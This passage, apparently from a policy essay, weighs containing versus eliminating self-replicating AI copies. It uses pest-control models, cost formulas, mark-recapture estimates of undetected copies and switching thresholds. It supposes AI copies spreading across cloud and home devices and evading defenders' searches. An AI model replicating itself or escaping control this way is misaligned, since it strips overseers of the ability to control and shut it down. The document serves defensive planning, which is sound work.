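Closing open computers also makes elimination easier. A team that removes 1,000 copies a day can shrink a population that doubles weekly only if it has fewer than 10,100 copies. Suppose there are 15,000, and a repair closes half of the open computers. If copies choose their targets at random, they then succeed about half as often, and the doubling time rises to two weeks. This raises the team's limit to about 20,200 copies, so it can clear the population in 27 days.

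Closing computers to the AI can also keep its population from growing faster than the team can remove copies. If M computers are open, and growth slows steadily as copies fill them, the population adds at most rM/4 copies a day. A team that removes K copies a day can therefore shrink a population of any size if M is below 4K/r. For weekly doubling and 1,000 removals a day, that is about 40,000 open computers.

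Gruetzemacher's order, containment first and elimination second, fits these results. If the AI is spreading faster than their team can remove it, a planner should close off systems to it before concluding that elimination is impossible. The insect programmes had fewer opportunities to block spread in this way, which is one reason their switch from eradication to containment tended to be permanent.

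### Defences that improve

Slowing the spread of the emerald ash borer mostly postponed the same expenses. Slowing replicating AI could be more useful if defenders use the time to find better ways to detect copies or to repair old devices.

The cost formula can include the chance that better defences will end the problem. If that chance is 20 per cent each year, the planner adds 20 percentage points to the discount rate, because each future year of costs is less likely to happen. In the original example, the cost of limiting the range falls from $500 million to $100 million, while elimination still costs about $290 million, so it would be better to limit the range and wait for better defences.

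The replicators may also improve, by switching to newer open models as companies publish them or by using smaller models that run on more hardware. If the yearly costs of limiting the range and removing new releases grew by 3 per cent a year, the planner would subtract 3 percentage points from the discount rate. Limiting the range would then cost $1,250 million and elimination about $475 million. To argue for waiting, the planner therefore needs evidence that defences against this population are improving faster than the population itself, not just evidence of general progress in AI, which helps both sides.

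### A small chance of irreversible disaster

The cost rule compares average costs, which a rare disaster can greatly increase. For the copies that double every four days, elimination costs $820 million and limiting the range costs $500 million. If the remaining copies could also cause an irreversible loss worth $1 trillion, a chance of about 1 in 60,000 a year would be enough to make elimination the better plan.

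Nobody can estimate very small probabilities for replicating AI. Pest planners sometimes deal with this problem by looking at bad outcomes separately. *A safety rule approach to surveillance and eradication of biological invasions* compares two plans for the Asian longhorned beetle around Toronto, one with the lowest average cost and one that best controls the worst 1 per cent of costs. The two plans switch between policies at different points. A government could likewise decide how bad an outcome it is willing to risk before it compares average costs.

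The best reply from supporters of containment is that elimination still leaves some risk. A new release could cause the same disaster, and last resorts such as those Vermeer examined could cause another. The planner should therefore count only the difference in risk between elimination and containment. That difference could be large for capable agents that still run in only a few data centres. It is probably small for a weak model that anyone can download and release again.

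### What to measure before switching

A failed search is not enough reason to give up on elimination, because it might have failed for reasons that are easy to fix.

| Measurement | Result that favours limiting the range |
|---|---|
| Running copies and their doubling time | Numbers stay above K/r even after defenders close systems |
| Removals a day, when copies are common and when they are rare | Removals fall sharply as copies become rare |
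| Share of copies missed | Separate searches keep finding different copies |
| New releases | Copies keep coming from a source nobody can stop |
| Damage by type of system | Most of it would fall on systems that owners can close |
| Cost of keeping systems closed | It is low, including the cost to ordinary users |
| Worst plausible outcome | The remaining copies are too weak to cause an irreversible disaster |

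The number of missed copies is the hardest to measure, but defenders could estimate it as wildlife biologists estimate animal populations, by searching twice with different methods and counting how many turn up both times. If cloud companies find 400 copies, network operators find 300, and 120 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 400 × 300 ÷ 120 = 1,000. The two searches found 580 different copies, so about 420 remain undetected. This estimate will be too low if some copies can evade both searches, so defenders should also test their methods on harmless decoys they have planted.

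To measure new releases, investigators have to trace where copies came from. This mattered for diplomacy in RAND's crisis exercise, but it also matters for choosing a strategy. Eliminating a hundred copies may be worthwhile if they all descend from one accident, but it is less likely to be if a hundred people each released one, because more releases will probably follow.

A decision to limit the range should be open to reversal. The best reason to return to elimination would be a new method that works on every copy at once, such as a patch for a vulnerability they all depend on or a hidden command that shuts them down. In 2023 someone used such a command to disable Mozi, a large network of hacked household devices. Arresting the person behind repeated releases, or finding evidence that the remaining copies had become much more dangerous, could also justify another attempt.

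Officials should set these conditions in advance and leave a gap between the two switching points, so that small changes in the population don't make them switch back and forth. They might start limiting the range when the population passes K/r and resume elimination only when it falls below half of K/r. A team working at full speed can clear a population of half K/r in one doubling time.

Officials should also keep the existing restrictions in force while they change strategy. Cadotte shows that alternating between two sets of controls can make a population grow even if either set alone would eliminate it. Imagine that a crackdown on cloud accounts drives each cloud copy to start two copies on home devices before it stops, while copies already on home devices die out. A crackdown on home devices drives each copy there to start two in the cloud, while copies already in the cloud die out.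 Either crackdown would end the population if officials maintained it, but if they alternate each generation, the number of copies keeps doubling.
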